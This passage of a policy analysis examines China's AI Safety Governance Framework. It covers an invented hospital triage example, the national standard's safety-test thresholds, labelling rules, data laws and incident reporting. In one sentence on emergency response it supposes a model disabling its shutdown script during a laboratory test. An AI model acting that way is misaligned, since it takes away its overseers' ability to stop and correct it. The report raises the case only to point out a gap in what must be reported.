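This looseness may help tests keep up with the technology. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in the 央广网 report that the content, scope and settings of tests should change as the technology does, with both periodic assessments and emergency tests. A fixed list of test questions would date quickly, but a minimum interval between tests or a rule requiring a new test after every major update would not.

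### An invented example: a hospital's triage assistant

In this invented case, a hospital wants an AI assistant for its emergency department. Patients type their symptoms into a tablet, the assistant suggests one of four levels of urgency, and a nurse decides. A software firm builds the assistant by downloading an open-weight language model and fine-tuning it on 40,000 of the hospital's old triage notes.

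In the research and development stage, the model's developer tests the base model, keeps earlier versions and publishes the model's known limits. The developer probably doesn't know that the hospital uses the model, so it cannot test for that use. The software firm also belongs in this stage, because fine-tuning produces a new model that needs its own tests and saved versions.

The hospital is also involved, since it supplied the notes. If its nurses used to underrate chest pain in women, the assistant will probably learn to do the same. It is unclear who should check for this, because the firm knows how to test for bias but only the hospital can work out which old decisions were wrong.

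When building and deploying a system, the firm checks the libraries and plug-ins it used. If it follows version 1.0's advice to providers, it also reviews the model developer's statement of responsibility. Licences for open models often disclaim liability, so the firm may be unable to pass responsibility back to the developer.

According to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller transcript of Wen Yuheng's China Central Television interview, the current version, 3.0, specifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, and so draws "red lines". Under that version, the firm would also need to look up these prohibitions. The hospital's own technicians connect the assistant to its patient records. If they write the connecting software themselves, the firm's check will miss any flaw in it unless the contract also covers their work.

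**Operation and management.** Suppose the firm releases an update in March, and the share of suggestions that nurses reject rises from 5% to 12%. The hospital sees the change in its logs, but the firm holds the previous version of the model. The firm also needs the logs to find the fault, and they are full of health data that the hospital should not simply hand over.

According to 央广网, companies following version 3.0 should be able to discover a problem, locate its source and deal with it. In this case the hospital discovers the problem and the firm has to locate its source, so the contract should state who can order a rollback outside working hours. The hospital should also be able to return to triage without the assistant while it waits for the firm.

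**Access and use.** Both the nurse and the patient are users. The nurse should treat the assistant's suggestion as one piece of evidence, which is hard to do on a busy night, especially because the assistant is usually right.

Much of the advice to the public does not help the patient. Someone with chest pain cannot compare providers or read the terms of service, and has to enter symptoms, which are sensitive information. Version 1.0 at least limits its warning to sensitive information entered "unnecessarily", so the patient could leave out an employer's name or an identity number. In practice, the hospital has to take these precautions for the patient by choosing the product carefully, asking only for what triage requires, and letting patients speak to a nurse instead.

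### Is it better to arrange the advice by stage?

The lists in version 1.0 offer some support for SESEC's view that the new order leaves fewer gaps. TC260 asked service providers, but not key-sector users, to report incidents to the authorities. A hospital running a downloaded model without an outside provider would have found no advice on reporting in its own list. The advice on rollback was likewise addressed to developers, though anyone who runs a model may need it. Under the new order, advice for the operation stage applies to whoever operates the system.

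The software firm in the example benefits too. Under version 1.0 it was both a developer and a provider, so it had to combine two lists that overlapped on testing and warnings to users. Under 2.0 it can follow the guidelines through its project from start to finish.

The change makes the advice harder for the hospital to use. The hospital has a part in all four stages, but only a small one in the first, and it has to pick out the relevant lines from advice that mostly concerns engineers. A large hospital with a legal department can do this, but a county hospital that buys the same product may read only the part on access and use and miss the advice on logs.

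Guidance by stage also makes it easier for each organisation to assume that another is acting. The firm and the hospital in the example could both read a guideline on monitoring and each leave the work to the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that risk management may work better when different actors contribute complementary practices across the life cycle. This requires each actor to know which practices it is responsible for.

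The four stages also leave a gap, because no heading covers withdrawing a system. When the hospital replaces its assistant, somebody has to delete the patient data from the firm's servers and decide what to do with a model trained on 40,000 triage notes. Version 1.0 made the developer, here the firm, responsible for handling user data at the end of a product's life.

On balance, ordering the guidelines by stage suits companies that build AI better than organisations that mainly buy it. TC260 could serve both by adding a table with the guidelines down the side and the four kinds of actor across the top, similar to the table at the end of Version 1.0 that matches risks to countermeasures and governance measures. A hospital could then find the guidelines that apply to it in the column for key-sector users.

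## Which recommendations are backed by binding rules

Companies that offer public chatbots in China already have legal duties that overlap with five of the framework's commitments: content labelling, safety testing, transparency, data security and emergency response. The labelling commitment matches existing rules most closely, and data security violations carry some of the heaviest fines. The rules largely do not cover weapons knowledge and loss of control, the gravest risks in version 2.0.

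### Content labelling

Framework 2.0 recommends watermarking AI output and making its origin traceable. China also has binding rules on labelling. In March 2025, the CAC and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, alongside a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, with the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, two weeks before the framework's release. They bind the companies that generate content, the platforms that spread it and the users who upload it.

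The visible label is text, a sound or a graphic that tells people AI made the content. Services need one when their output could mislead the public, as with human-like writing, cloned voices and swapped faces. On an image, the height of the letters must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. A video must show its label for at least two seconds at the start.

The embedded label is in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. It marks the content as AI-generated, identifies the service provider, and includes a reference number. Metadata is easy to lose because a screenshot creates a new file without it. A watermark in the image itself would often survive, but the Measures only encourage watermarks, and the framework goes further than the law on this point.

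Platforms must check uploads for embedded labels and tell viewers when they find one. If there is no embedded label but the uploader declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. Someone who removes the label and doesn't declare the content breaks the rules, but the platform may not detect it.

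A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user requests this. The user agreement must then make the user responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep records for at least six months.

The Measures set no fine of their own. Authorities punish violations under other laws, so the penalty depends on which of those laws the conduct breaks. Version 2.0, according to Jiang, advises officials to use deepfake detection when collecting evidence, but the Measures place no duty on these officials.

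### Safety testing

Version 2.0 of the framework calls for an AI safety assessment system but gives no pass marks. The binding rule is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, which require a provider to carry out a safety assessment if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. Violations lead to penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them.

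The numbers are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. China's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards administration (SAC) issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, but a provider would still find it hard to ignore because it supports the official filing process that many public AI services have to complete.

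| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
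| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Providers draw the questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that they update monthly. They must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". That limit and the 90% pass mark are in the main text of the standard, while the sample sizes are in an appendix of reference methods.

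These figures are far more precise than anything in the framework's guidelines, but they are fairly lenient. A model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A model that answers acceptably 89% of the time, just below the 90% threshold, would pass about one test in six by chance.

A model can also meet the overall pass mark while failing badly in one area. A bank of 2,000 questions may include as few as 50 on a particular kind of discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these, and a model that failed all of them could still score 97.5%.

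The 31 risks cover political and other prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. They do not explicitly include weapons design or loss of control, so a provider could meet every threshold without testing for the extreme risks that drew much attention to version 2.0.

CSET, which translated the text by SAMR and SAC, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. The check on personal information supports this doubt. A tester samples at least 4,000 items from the training data, and each one that contains personal information needs the person's consent or another lawful basis. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without either, the sample would include at least one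 such item about 98% of the time, and the provider would fail. Few developers who collect text from the web could pass unless regulators interpreted "another lawful basis" broadly.

The Interim Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. According to Concordia AI's summary, the *Science* article that urged caution on advanced open models also describes exemptions for research and for open-sourcing models. A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights can follow the framework's advice but has no equivalent test to pass.

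### Transparency

Geopolitechs lists explainability, user guidance and complaint channels among the recommendations in version 2.0 of the framework. China's binding rules require disclosure to both the regulator and users.

Providers disclose information to the regulator through algorithm filing, a form of registration. The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, in force since 1 March 2022, require a provider whose service could shape public opinion to file within ten working days of launch. The provider tells the CAC what type of algorithm it uses and for what purpose, and submits a self-assessment report. The 2023 Interim Measures apply the same duty to generative AI services.

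A provider that fails to file can receive a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). That sum is very small for a large technology company, so losing permission to operate is probably the stronger threat.

Users receive less information than the regulator. Under the 2022 Provisions, a provider must tell users that an algorithm is recommending content and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. For generative AI, SAMR and SAC add that a website or app must explain in an easily visible place the service's suitable uses and limits, and which personal information it collects and why. It must also summarise the models and algorithms it uses. Providers need a complaint channel and a time limit for handling complaints.

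Binding rules only partly back the framework's recommendation on explainability. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their interests, and can refuse a decision made by automation alone. The law does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, so a bank that uses an algorithm to reject a loan might name the main factors without being able to explain how the model weighed them.

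### Data security

Version 2.0 recommends keeping sensitive weapons-related data out of training sets and advising users not to enter sensitive information. The binding laws mainly address other dangers, such as the misuse of personal information and leaks of data important to the state.

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law on 1 November 2021. Both apply to organisations that handle data, including hospitals and banks that use AI only internally. The maximum fine for serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since 1 January 2025, also require generative AI providers to strengthen the security of their training data.

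SAMR and SAC turn some of these duties into specific steps. A provider needs consent to train on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Users must have a convenient way to stop the provider from training on what they type, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen. This helps even people who cannot follow the framework's advice to be careful, such as the patient in the triage example.

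A companion standard covers the data used for training and fine-tuning. China issued the final version in April 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft. In the draft, safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. Developers therefore have detailed instructions for filtering political content, but none of the data laws requires them to filter out weapons knowledge.

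The laws are also hard to apply to trained models. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that sensitive information can remain hidden in a model's parameters and leak later. The personal information law gives people a right to deletion, but deleting a record from the training files does not change the trained model. If deletion is technically difficult, the law instead requires the organisation to stop all processing except storage and protection. It is unclear whether running the trained model counts as processing the old record.

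Wang Zhiwei, the official whose centre helped draft version 3.0, acknowledged this kind of problem in the 央广网 report. Wang said that compliance requirements and technical tools both need strengthening where AI risks overlap with data security and personal information protection.

### Emergency response

For emergencies, version 2.0 recommends circuit breakers, a way to return to an earlier version of a system, and shared risk databases. TC260 published a separate practice guide on AI emergency response on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. The guide is voluntary and mainly addresses service providers.

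As Concordia AI describes it, the guide covers three types of incident. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, including instructions for hacking. Data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service until it stops. A company grades an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The four grades are:

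| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
| 4 | General | |

The company should set up a response team, run drills, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. When something goes wrong, it grades the incident, contains it (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model), and reports to the regulator. It then reviews what happened and updates its plans.

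A separate text, the CAC's Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, makes reporting mandatory for many of these incidents. The Measures use a similar four-level scale, and their deadlines apply to the top three levels. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, central government bodies two hours, and most other network operators four. For example, a chatbot company that leaked the personal information of more than a million people would have to report within four hours.

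Under the Measures, this duty covers only events that harm networks, systems or data and have a wider negative effect. If a model disabled its shutdown script during a laboratory test and caused no damage, the developer would probably not have to report it. The practice guide does not cover such a case either, since Concordia AI finds no reference in it to loss of control. A shared risk database would need to collect harmless failures of this kind, though.

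Penalties for failing to report come from other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law. China's legislature amended that law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). It also added Article 20, under which the state will support AI research, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. These tasks resemble the framework's governance measures, but Concordia AI concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

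### Does the framework lead to standards?

Sheehan and Singer credit the framework with a "track record of driving the creation of domestic AI standards". The order of events only partly supports this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260 publishes a technical document on generative AI safety |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard based on that document |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 |
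| 14 September 2024 | The CAC publishes draft labelling rules |
| January 2025 | TC260 publishes a draft plan of standards to implement Framework 1.0 |
| March–April 2025 | Final labelling rules, then the final generative AI safety standard |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 |
| 22 September 2025 | Emergency response guide |
| 25 September 2025 | TC260 calls for drafters of a risk-grading standard |
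| July 2026 | Draft risk-grading standard |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 |

The generative AI safety standard cannot have originated in the framework, because a draft existed four months before version 1.0. The origin of the labelling rules is less clear. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reports that version 1.0 promised standards and regulations requiring explicit (visible) and implicit (embedded) labels, which later became mandatory. But TC260 had already issued a labelling guide in 2023, and the CAC published its draft labelling rules only five days after version 1.0. Officials must have been working on both at the same time, so version 1.0 was more an announcement of the labelling rules than their cause.

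A similar objection applies to the emergency guide, which TC260 could hardly have written in the week after version 2.0 was released. Version 1.0 may have influenced the guide, since according to MLex it had called for an emergency response regime. Version 2.0's recommendations on labelling and safety tests largely restated work that regulators had already finished.

The best evidence for Sheehan and Singer's claim is the risk-grading standard, because the call for drafters came only after version 2.0 had set out its five risk levels. SESEC calls this standard *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. But the draft is not binding, and two months after publishing it, TC260 still included its own grading principles in an appendix to version 3.0.

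A TC260 technical document can gain force by becoming a national standard, as the February 2024 document on generative AI safety did within 14 months. Regulators can use that standard in a compulsory filing process. But the 2024 document already contained sample sizes and pass rates that the standard's drafters could build on. The framework's provisions on weapons data and emergency stops would need much more work before anyone could turn them into a test.

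The table compares the framework's five commitments with the rules in force in late 2026.

| Recommendation in 2.0 | Binding counterpart | Precision of the rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and trace AI content | Labelling Measures and GB 45438, September 2025 | High, down to the size of the lettering | Penalties under other laws |
| Build a safety assessment system | Interim Measures, August 2023, supported by the voluntary GB/T 45654 | High for content, with no test for loss of control | Filing; correction orders and suspension |
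| Explain models and inform users | Algorithm Provisions, March 2022; Interim Measures | Moderate for disclosure, low for explanations | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan for failing to file |
| Exclude weapons data; protect sensitive information | Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, 2021; network data rules, January 2025 | High on consent, with no rule on filtering weapons knowledge | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
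| Prepare emergency stops, rollback and shared risk records | Incident reporting Measures, November 2025 | High on deadlines, with no rule on emergency stops | Fines of up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
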